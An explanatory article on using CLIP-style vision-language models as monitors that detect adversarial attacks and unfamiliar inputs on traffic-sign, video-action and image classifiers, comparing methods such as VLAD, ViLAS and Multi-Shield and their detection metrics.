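# Vision-language models as monitors that detect anomalies and attacks in other vision systems

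## What does it mean for one vision model to monitor another?

A vision-language monitor is a second model that runs beside a camera-based system, examines the same images, and raises an alarm when something does not fit. The monitored model, called the primary system, can be a traffic-sign classifier, an object detector, a model that names the action in a video clip, or the policy that steers a robot from its camera. The monitor is usually a contrastive image-text model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. An outside check is attractive because a vision model can be very confident even when it is badly wrong, so its own confidence is a poor warning of errors.

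Traffic signs are the standard example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers that pass for graffiti on a real stop sign. A human driver would still have seen a stop sign, but their classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" in every lab photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

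A second model can check the classifier's answer by looking at the same photograph. *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) proposes this arrangement for cars. Its monitor, ViLAS, takes the photograph and the list of sign names that the classifier can output, and scores the photograph against each name. If the classifier gives the speed limit the highest probability but the monitor scores "stop" highest, the monitor flags the sign. This does not correct the classifier's answer, so the car still needs a rule for what to do when a sign is flagged.

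It is less clear how far the danger extends to cars on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced published attacks using publicly available models and tested them on four commercial car models. The attacks succeeded in only 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But these attacks tried to hide signs rather than change their meaning, and the cars' systems stored any sign they detected until the car passed it. Hiding a sign therefore requires the attack to work throughout the approach, while making a false sign appear requires it to work only once. Making a stop sign read as a speed limit involves some of both, so the 6.67% success rate does not directly apply.

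### What there is to catch

Stickers on a stop sign are one kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a model answer wrongly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Let a classifier assign a score $g_k(x)$ to each class $k$, and let it correctly place the image $x$ in class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

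$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

$d$ measures how much the image has changed, and $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget, is the largest change allowed. Often $\epsilon$ limits how far any single pixel value may move. A common budget, 8/255, allows eight steps on the 255-step scale of ordinary digital colour. The formula assumes that $c$ is still correct for $z$. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by adding a human annotator, whose answer must stay the same while the classifier's changes. For stickers, this condition matters more than the limit on change, since anyone can see them.

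The alterations take several forms. A whole-image perturbation changes every pixel slightly. In practice this requires access to the digital image, because a camera may not register changes that small on a real object. A patch or sticker changes a small region as strongly as the attacker likes. Attackers can also use light, and the attacks that Chattopadhyay and colleagues catalogue include projected beams and a carefully placed shadow. Physical attacks are harder because one pattern has to work from many distances and angles. Eykholt and colleagues optimised a single sticker pattern over many views of the sign, confined it to a graffiti-shaped mask, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A monitor that reacts to faint noise across a whole picture may not react to a clean-edged sticker, so results on one form are weak evidence about another.

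A vision system can receive images it cannot handle even when nobody is attacking it. Most classifiers rely on a closed-world assumption that the images they receive in use come from the same distribution as their training images. A classifier with 43 traffic-sign classes will assign one of those classes even to a billboard, which is an out-of-distribution input. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish semantic shift, where the object belongs to no known class, from covariate shift, where a known class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon stop sign. They also point out that CLIP's training data covered so much of the web that the old definition, "different from the training data", no longer identifies the right images. For a CLIP-based test, an input is therefore out of distribution if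 it belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

Vision models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. The classifier that misread the stickered stop sign was 91% accurate on its own test set, so it misread about nine in a hundred signs there without any attack. A conflict between two models looks much the same whether it was caused by stickers, an unknown sign or an ordinary error.

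### How CLIP matches pictures with text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and another that does the same for a text. It then maps both embeddings linearly into a shared space and scales them to length one. The cosine similarity of an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ is therefore their dot product $u\cdot v$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

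Training works on a batch of $N$ pairs at a time; Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$. The model computes the similarity of every image with every text in the batch, $N^2$ numbers in all. $N$ of them belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to false ones. With $s$ for the logit scale, a learned number that multiplies every similarity, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

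The first fraction is the probability of picking image $i$'s own caption out of all $N$ captions, and the second is the probability of picking caption $i$'s own image out of all $N$ images. Lowering the loss makes the embeddings of true pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the words of each caption, but dropped this approach because the model learned far more slowly.

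A trained CLIP can classify images without task-specific training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder embeds it. CLIP embeds the image, computes its similarity to each prompt, multiplies the similarities by the logit scale, and converts the results into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the sum). It predicts the class with the highest probability. The wording of the prompts affects accuracy, partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous: "crane" could mean a bird or a machine. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over class names alone, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching a well-known classifier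 trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

CLIP is attractive as a monitor because its class list is only text, so someone who wants to watch a different primary system can write a different list. But Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and recognising German traffic signs, the kind of task the stop-sign example requires.

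The logit scale looks like a technicality, and it decides what the probabilities mean. CLIP's raw similarities for different prompts often lie close together. Take an image whose similarities with three prompts are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20:

| Logit scale | First prompt (0.30) | Second prompt (0.25) | Third prompt (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 14.3 (value at the start of training) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
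| 100 (the maximum allowed) | 0.993 | 0.007 | nearly 0 |

Scaling the similarities never changes their ranking, but it raises the apparent certainty from almost none to almost total. A monitor that skips the scaling gets a nearly flat distribution for almost any picture, so comparing it with a confident classifier will show a large gap whether or not anything is wrong. A softmax also depends only on the differences between similarities, so 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00 give the same three probabilities as 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. A probability of 0.993 therefore means that one prompt fits much better than the others, though it may still fit the picture poorly.

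CLIP still seems to be the usual choice for monitoring work in 2026. Miyai and colleagues found in 2024 that research on out-of-distribution detection used it almost exclusively. Two papers from 2026 also use it, though two papers are thin evidence about a whole field. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack detector on it, and *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a CLIP model, fine-tuned on traffic signs, names the signs along a road. There are newer contrastive models, such as Google's SigLIP, and some builders train their own, such as ViLAS, a small model trained on German sign images with CLIP's loss. Generative vision-language models, which take an image and answer in sentences, are a different kind of tool but can do some of the same work.

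### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

Most digital attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the classifier's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why tiny changes are enough to fool a model. If a model behaves roughly linearly, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With many thousands of pixels, this shift is large even when each change is invisible. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In one of the paper's tests on handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

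Six attacks recur in the experiments on monitors:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: it adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ to the image, where $J$ is the classifier's loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.
- Carlini-Wagner searches for a small change that produces the wrong answer, by minimising the size of the change and a penalty on the classifier's scores together.
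- DeepFool treats the network as approximately linear and heads for the nearest boundary between classes.
- Square changes square regions at random and keeps what helps, using only the model's outputs.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square.

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute gradients. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls full knowledge of the system, including its parameters, white-box access. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

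A monitor complicates these terms, because the attacker may know about either or both of two models. Mumcu and Yilmaz, in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, test their video monitor, VLAD, in what they call the white-box scenario, the most challenging one for the detector. The attacker has full access to the action recogniser, but the attacks target only that model and take no account of the monitor, so they are non-adaptive. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence and tries to defeat both models at once. NIST wants new defences to face strong adaptive attacks, because later attacks have so often broken published defences. When a paper on monitors reports a white-box result, it is worth checking which model the attacker had access to.

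Even an attacker who ignores the monitor may fool it by accident. Adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model often fools another with a different design or different training data. Transfer is usually partial. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 40.9% when they fed a network images made for a sister network, less than half the rate for images made against the network itself. Transfer also occurs with physical objects. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars covering about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Although the attack was not tailored to the deployed networks, four standard classifiers, each tested at four distances, read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. Transfer lets an attacker without access to a model develop the attack on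 a substitute. It is a more basic problem for an agreement check, which compares the two models' answers, because the check raises no alarm if the attack pushes both models towards the same wrong answer.

### How many alarms?

A monitor usually gives each input a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that score above the threshold. Papers more often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

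AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but poor for planning, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.95 and still produce very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose the first scores 90% of attacked images higher than any clean image but cannot distinguish the other 10% from clean ones. It can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. Suppose the second scores 90% of clean images lower than any attacked image but cannot distinguish the other 10% from attacked ones. It must flag 9% of all clean images to catch 90% of attacks.

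False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one sign in 10,000 carries an attack. Over 10,000 signs, the operator should expect about 500 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, like the one Mumcu and Yilmaz built for video, about 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Their method does let the operator choose the false-alarm rate, by scoring a collection of clean inputs and setting the threshold at a percentile of those scores. The 95th percentile gives about 5% false alarms, provided that later inputs resemble the collection. However, their clean videos include only those that the primary system classified correctly, so the measured false-alarm rate excludes any alarms raised on the system's ordinary mistakes.

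Robust accuracy measures the outcome instead of the score. For a classifier alone, it is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both with and without the attack. It always depends on the attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case, a version that used slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. When a monitor is attached, papers often count an alarm as a success too, because a refused input is assumed to do no harm. A monitor that flags everything would then score 100%, so this figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

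### Three ways to use the second model

The agreement check in the stop-sign story is one design. It needs the primary system's answer, preferably with probabilities, and compares it with the image-text model's answer for the same labels. Because the check uses the primary system's answer, it might catch an ordinary mistake as well as an attack.

Another design inspects only the image for signs of tampering. Krakover and colleagues compare each image with ten captions, such as "An image with noise", and use 200 clean images to learn which similarities are normal. Such a monitor can work with any classifier without access to it. However, it cannot detect when the classifier mislabels an unaltered image, because it never receives the classifier's output.

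The monitor can also test for unfamiliar content by checking whether the image fits any class name on the primary system's list. A billboard should fail this test, but a stop sign with stickers should pass if CLIP still embeds it close to "stop sign", because stop signs are on the list. All three designs can start from the same CLIP image embedding, so running them together adds little computation, though each produces its own false alarms.

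## How does comparing two models' answers expose an attack?

An agreement check works only if the attack changes the primary system's answer but leaves the monitor's roughly the same. The monitor must therefore be good enough at the task to agree with the primary system on ordinary inputs, and the attack must transfer poorly between the two models.

### Turning a disagreement into a number

Mumcu and Yilmaz's video monitor, VLAD, runs alongside an action recogniser, which takes a clip and assigns a probability to every action on a list. VLAD takes the same clip and list. It selects 32 evenly spaced frames, uses CLIP to compute the similarity between each frame and each action label, and averages each label's similarities over the frames. A softmax turns these averages into probabilities, and the alarm score measures how much they differ from the recogniser's.

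Averaging makes it hard to disturb the monitor through a single frame, since each frame contributes only 1/32 of each average. It also discards the order of the frames, so VLAD produces much the same output for a clip of someone sitting down when the clip runs backwards. The monitor can therefore distinguish actions only by how they look in still frames.

The score uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $p$ for the recogniser's probabilities and $q$ for the monitor's, it is

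$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but its value generally changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places. VLAD averages the two directions, and the average simplifies:

$$\alpha = \tfrac12\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right] = \tfrac12\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

No label can make the sum smaller, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A label adds a lot when one model gives it a high probability and the other gives it a very low one.

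Take a clip of someone playing a guitar and a list of only three actions:

| | Playing guitar | Playing violin | Washing dishes | Score α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Recogniser's answer, clean clip | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| What each label adds to the score | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Recogniser's answer, attacked clip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | |
| What each label adds to the score | 1.04 | 0.055 | 1.23 | 2.32 |

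The attack raises the score nearly fortyfold. Almost all of the increase comes from two labels, the one the recogniser gave before the attack and the one it gave after. The example assumes that the attack does not change the monitor's probabilities. If it also moved them towards washing dishes, the score would fall again.

Even the clean clip scores above zero, so the operator sets the threshold at a percentile of clean scores. With 6,200 clean clips and the 95th percentile, the threshold is the 5,890th lowest score. The method needs no other fitting or training, and the recogniser only has to supply its list of probabilities.

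### When the attack leaves the recogniser unsure

Some attacks succeed without making the recogniser confident in the wrong action. The recogniser may give that action a probability of only 0.40 and spread the rest over other labels. This answer is closer to the monitor's probabilities than a confident wrong answer would be, so its score is lower and may fall below the threshold.

Mumcu and Yilmaz therefore tested two versions. VLAD-1 uses the recogniser's probabilities as they are. VLAD-2 replaces them with a one-hot vector, which has 1 for the predicted label and 0 for every other label. A wrong label then produces the same vector whether the recogniser gave it a high or low probability, and the score depends almost entirely on how much probability the monitor gives to the label the recogniser chose.

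Taken literally, the formula breaks down here. The divergence from $q$ to the one-hot vector divides by zero for every label the recogniser did not choose, so every input would score infinity. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not explain how they avoid this. A common remedy is to replace each zero with a tiny positive number. With a floor of $\varepsilon$ and the recogniser's choice written as $j$, the score is approximately

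$$\alpha \approx \tfrac12\left[-\ln q_j + (1-q_j)\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - H(q)\right],$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy, measures how spread out the monitor's probabilities are. Both of the terms that contain $q_j$ grow as $q_j$ shrinks. The choice of $\varepsilon$ changes the size of all the scores but has little effect on their order, and the threshold comes from clean scores on the same scale.

The next table shows both versions applied to the guitar clip, with a floor of one in a million. It also includes a monitor with nearly flat probabilities, like those CLIP gives if its similarities aren't multiplied by the logit scale.

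| Recogniser's answer | Confident monitor (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | Nearly flat monitor (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| VLAD-1, clean (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| VLAD-1, confident attack (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 2.32 | 0.86 |
| VLAD-1, hesitant attack (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| VLAD-2, clean | 1.19 | 4.47 |
| VLAD-2, either attack | 7.75 | 4.72 |

When the monitor spreads its probability evenly across the classes, VLAD-1 wrongly rates the clean answer as more suspicious than the answer produced by the hesitant attack. The attacked answer is also spread almost evenly, so it matches the monitor better than the confident clean answer does. VLAD-2 correctly rates the attacked answer as more suspicious, but only by a small margin.

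This may have happened in the real experiments. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not mention a logit scale, and in one of their tests VLAD-1 had an AUROC of 0.265, so attacked clips usually scored lower than clean ones. But flatness cannot be the whole explanation, because the same attack left another recogniser with even lower confidence in its wrong answers, and VLAD-1 did slightly better than chance there.

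### What VLAD caught

The experiments used Kinetics-400, a collection of video clips labelled with 400 human actions. The primary systems were four recognisers: CSN, SlowFast and X3D, which are convolutional networks, and MViT, a transformer. For each recogniser, Mumcu and Yilmaz chose between 7,700 and 8,000 clips that it classified correctly. They used 80% of these to set the threshold, and tested VLAD on the rest and on attacked copies of them.

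Of the four attacks, PGD and FGSM were applied to every frame, the One Frame Attack altered a single frame, and the Flickering Attack changed the frames' colours. For comparison, Mumcu and Yilmaz ran two earlier defences that use no language. Advit predicts frames from the motion in the clip and checks whether the recogniser gives the same answer for the predicted frames. Shuffle puts the frames in random order, and Mumcu and Yilmaz turned it into a detector by measuring how much the answer changed.

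These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four recognisers:

| Attack | Recogniser's probability for the wrong label | Advit | Shuffle | VLAD-1 | VLAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| FGSM | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One Frame | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Flickering | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| All 16 tests | | 0.552 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.911 |

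VLAD-1 does best against attacks that make the recogniser confident. It falls below chance on the flickering attack, which doesn't make the recogniser confident. VLAD-2 does slightly worse than VLAD-1 against PGD but much better elsewhere. Its lowest AUROC across the 16 tests was 0.837, while Shuffle dropped to 0.211 in one of them.

Mumcu and Yilmaz write that VLAD beat the earlier methods in all but two tests, but that count uses whichever of VLAD's two versions did better in each test. An operator has to pick one version before knowing which attack will come. On its own, VLAD-2 lost to Advit or Shuffle in four of the 16 tests, three of them on MViT. VLAD-2 is still clearly the best single choice, mainly because none of its results are terrible.

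Mumcu and Yilmaz also varied the strength of PGD, from a budget of 0.003 to 0.3 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Both versions of VLAD performed about equally well across this range, while Advit did poorly against weak attacks and Shuffle against strong ones. VLAD's consistency is what one would expect if the attack hardly affects CLIP, since a stronger attack makes little difference to the comparison once the recogniser has switched labels.

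None of these figures shows what share of attacks VLAD catches at a given false-alarm rate, so they are much stronger evidence for choosing VLAD-2 over Shuffle than for installing VLAD-2 at all.

The exact formula seems to matter less than its inputs. In a smaller experiment with ten actions, 500 clips and MViT as the recogniser, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared several scores against PGD and FGSM. The difference between the two models' highest probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.65, which is unsurprising because two models can be equally sure of different labels. Summing the absolute differences over all labels gave 0.83, VLAD-1 gave 0.92 and VLAD-2 gave 0.99. On the full list of 400 actions, VLAD-2 averaged about 0.89 for the same recogniser and attacks. The longer list probably explains part of that drop, since many of the 400 actions look alike in stills.

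### A custom monitor for traffic signs

Traffic signs are harder for CLIP to recognize, but a specialist model can learn them more easily because the classes are few and visually distinct, and labelled photographs are plentiful. Mumcu and Yilmaz kept the same score for ViLAS, their traffic-sign monitor, but replaced CLIP with a small model of their own. Its image encoder is ResNet50, a common convolutional network, and its text encoder is DistilBERT, a compact language model.

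Both models were trained on GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 kinds of sign, 39,209 training photographs and 12,630 test photographs. ResNet50 was first trained as an ordinary sign classifier, then trained together with DistilBERT using CLIP's loss, with ResNet50's class probabilities serving as the image embedding. The result is close to a second sign classifier with a text encoder attached. It loses CLIP's main convenience, because a new list of signs would need new labelled photographs and more training.

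The primary systems were VGG16, ResNet152, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer, four classifiers trained on the same photographs, with accuracies of 97% to 99%. Besides PGD and FGSM, Mumcu and Yilmaz used a patch attack and a light attack that imitates daylight or street lamps falling on the sign. They applied both to existing photographs, so they did not test whether the patches or the light would work on a real road with a real camera. The comparison method, Denoise, removes noise from the image and measures how much the classifier's answer changes.

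| Attack | Denoise, AUROC | ViLAS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| FGSM | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Patch | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Light | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| All 16 tests | 0.75 | 0.94 |

ViLAS scored higher than Denoise in all 16 tests, but most of the gap comes from PGD. Denoise scored far below chance against PGD on three of the four classifiers, which means the classifier's answer changed less for attacked images than for clean ones. Without PGD, ViLAS averages 0.94 and Denoise 0.88. The two methods are nearly level against patches. Of the four attacks, patches are the most like the stickers on a real stop sign.

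The weakest results were against ResNet152, the classifier most like the monitor's image encoder. When Mumcu and Yilmaz used ResNet50 for both models, the check failed badly against PGD. Replacing the custom monitor with ordinary CLIP lowered the average to 0.43. So the good results depend on a monitor that is tailored to the task and does not process images too similarly to the primary system.

Mumcu and Yilmaz found that a simpler score worked almost as well. It is the classifier's probability for its chosen sign minus the monitor's probability for the same sign. The average AUROC fell by only 0.01, to 0.93, and the result against PGD on ResNet152 rose from 0.80 to 0.94. Together with VLAD-2's results, this suggests that detection depends mostly on the monitor's probability for the chosen label rather than on the rest of the distribution.

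The ViLAS tests, like the VLAD ones, leave out inputs that the primary system got wrong before any attack. This hides the alarms that such mistakes would raise. It also makes the clean half of the test easier, because an image that one model reads correctly is probably clearer than average for the other too. The hidden alarms can outnumber the measured ones. Suppose a recogniser is right on 80% of ordinary clips, and the monitor flags 5% of those and half of the rest. The monitor then raises an alarm on 14% of all ordinary clips, almost three times the 5% its operator chose. Most of those alarms would be useful, since they point to real mistakes, but someone still has to deal with them.

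### Refusing to answer unless both models agree

Multi-Shield, introduced by Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, uses no threshold. It pairs an image classifier with CLIP and abstains when the two choose different classes. Despite the paper's title, CLIP is an ordinary contrastive model, which classifies the image zero-shot using prompts such as "Picture of a parrot".

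Write $h(x, P_i)$ for the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for class $i$, and $j$ for the class that the classifier chose. The rejection score is

$$R(x) = \left|\max_i h(x, P_i) - h(x, P_j)\right|,$$

and the system abstains whenever $R(x) > 0$. The maximum can never be smaller than $h(x,P_j)$, so the absolute value makes no difference. $R$ is zero when the classifier chose CLIP's favourite class and positive otherwise.

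If the similarities for three classes are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 and the classifier picks the second, $R$ is 0.05 and the system abstains. It would also abstain if the top two similarities were 0.300 and 0.299. The logit scale doesn't affect the decision, because the rule depends only on which prompt has the highest similarity. In terms of CLIP's probabilities $q$ and logit scale $s$, the score is $R = \frac{1}{s}\ln(q_{\text{top}}/q_j)$. Multi-Shield is therefore similar to VLAD-2, since both check how CLIP rates the label that the primary system chose. Multi-Shield abstains unless CLIP ranks that label first, whereas VLAD-2 lets the operator set the lowest acceptable rating.

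Villani and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 against the classifier alone. Some classifiers were trained normally, and others were trained adversarially, meaning they learned from attacked images as well as clean ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the CLIP model's image encoder was fine-tuned on that task. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the classifiers in each row.

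| Dataset and classifiers | Clean accuracy, alone | Clean accuracy, with Multi-Shield | Robust accuracy, alone | Robust accuracy, with Multi-Shield | Abstentions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, five adversarially trained | 88.8 | 87.0 | 59.4 | 91.6 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet, four adversarially trained | 73.9 | 66.2 | 21.6 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
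| Caltech-101 (objects), three ordinary | 97.0 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Food-101 (dishes), three ordinary | 83.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds), three ordinary | 92.6 | 89.2 | 0.9 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes), three ordinary | 98.0 | 97.3 | 0.2 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

Abstentions count towards robust accuracy here, so the share of attacked images that received a correct answer is the second-to-last column minus the last. For ordinary classifiers, that share is close to zero. For I1, one of the ImageNet classifiers, Multi-Shield raised robust accuracy from 10.3% to 88.7%, but 78.7 points of that were abstentions. The share of attacked images with a correct label fell slightly, from 10.3% to 10.0%. It could not rise, because Multi-Shield can only approve or withhold the classifier's answers. The other 11.3% of attacked images got a wrong label that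 passed the check against CLIP.

Villani and colleagues count abstentions on clean images as errors, so the rule lowers accuracy whenever it withholds a correct answer. I1's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.8%, which means that Multi-Shield withheld one correct answer in ten. The loss was 7.1 to 8.0 points for the four ImageNet classifiers, somewhat more than the approximately 6% given in the paper's text, and under one point on STL-10. The loss depends largely on how often CLIP is right, since Multi-Shield withholds every correct answer that CLIP disputes. These figures leave out the clean images where the system withheld a wrong answer, so the total share of clean images without an answer must be at least as high and is probably higher.

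Text is less clearly responsible for the success. Villani and colleagues also tested two older methods that reject images using the classifier's own internal features. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the stronger of the two, Deep Neural Rejection, reached 96.1% robust accuracy, against 91.9% for Multi-Shield on the same samples. Multi-Shield did better on the three adversarially trained classifiers where they tested both, with 91.7% against 76.3% on one of them. Deep Neural Rejection also needs separate training for each class and much more memory, while Multi-Shield needs only the prompts. Those prompts must be meaningful, however, because labels like "Class 1" and "Class 2" give CLIP nothing to compare the image with.

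All of these figures apply only to an attacker who ignores CLIP. An attacker who targets both models lowers robust accuracy sharply, to 20.4% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

### After the alarm

A monitor has to finish in time for the primary system to act on its result, and speed does not seem to be the main obstacle. VLAD processed 290 frames a second on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, and 78 on a much older GTX 1080 Ti, so a 32-frame clip would take about 0.1 seconds on the first and 0.4 on the second. On the RTX 4090, ViLAS took 4.4 milliseconds per sign and CLIP took 9.3. The difference was much larger on a desktop processor without a graphics card, where ViLAS took 18.5 milliseconds and CLIP took 333.6. ViLAS also needs less disk space than CLIP (0.36 GB versus 1.6 GB), which could matter in a car.

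Deciding how the system should respond to an alarm is harder. Abstaining, as Multi-Shield does, suits tasks where a missing answer does little harm, such as sorting photographs. A car, however, keeps moving when its vision system abstains. If the car treats an unlabelled stop sign as no sign at all, the monitor has helped the attacker achieve much of the attack's purpose. Abstention is safe only when the system falls back on a cautious action, such as slowing down.

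The system can also defer to a person, another sensor or a slower model. A person can review flagged clips from a security camera, but is unlikely to have time to check a sign flagged by a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Deferring to another sensor helps only if that sensor can detect whatever is in doubt. Radar can confirm that an object is at the roadside, for example, but it cannot read the sign.

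Mumcu and Yilmaz go further and suggest using ViLAS as a backup classifier that overrides the original one when it detects an attack. This would restore a correct answer whenever ViLAS is right, but they do not report its accuracy in that role. When attacks are rare, the override would mostly act on false alarms. The primary classifiers were right on 97% to 99% of ordinary signs, and each time the monitor wrongly disagrees with a correct answer and raises an alarm, the override introduces a mistake. If the two models agree on the sign and differ only in confidence, overriding changes nothing. An override therefore makes most sense when the monitor is at least as accurate as the system it watches, which raises the question of why the monitor isn't the primary classifier.

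A defense can also work in stages, so that most inputs get a quick check and only suspicious ones get a check that takes more computation. *VALD* (Kadvil and Tal, 2026), not to be confused with VLAD, protects generative vision-language models this way. It first runs lightweight tests on the image, then looks for discrepancies between text embeddings if those tests raise suspicion, and finally tries to recover the right answer. Staging suits rare attacks because a false alarm at an early stage uses some extra computing time but need not prevent the system from answering.

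### Newer variants

Some later work checks for agreement between two predictions from a single model. *KoALA* (2025) describes a detector that stores an average embedding for each class and finds the class nearest to a new image's embedding in two ways, once by KL divergence and once by an $L_0$ distance, which counts how many coordinates differ. Small changes spread over many coordinates mainly affect the KL divergence, while the $L_0$ distance is meant to catch large changes to a few coordinates. If the two measures choose different classes, the system reports an attack. This method avoids running a second model, but it needs training to make both measures work on clean images. Both predictions also depend on the same encoder, so an attack that moves the whole embedding close to another class should make both measures choose that class and go undetected.

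Other projects use the vision-language model's knowledge in the primary system itself. The method in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* transfers some of it into the sign classifier during training. In the test with printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, the number of correct readings rose from 6 to 12 out of 16. This is a small sample of one sign, but each extra correct reading gives the car an answer it can use, whereas Multi-Shield could at best have withheld the wrong ones. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) goes further and uses fine-tuned generative vision-language models for the driving tasks, either one per task or one for all of them.

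Some detectors do not compare answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) treat CLIP as the system under attack and look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores it computes between an image and a fixed set of general prompts. Like the detector of Krakover and colleagues, theirs needs only the image. The monitor therefore does not have to be good at the primary system's task, whereas Multi-Shield's does, and Multi-Shield lost one correct answer in ten on ImageNet as a result.

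## Can the monitor recognise an attack from the image alone?

Many digital attacks leave a trace in an image's CLIP embedding, even when they target a different classifier. A monitor can check for that trace without receiving the classifier's output. This works very well when the attack spreads noise over the whole image, but much less well when it makes only the smallest change needed to fool the classifier. Most of the highest published scores come from attacks on CLIP itself, which are probably easier to detect than attacks on a separate primary system.

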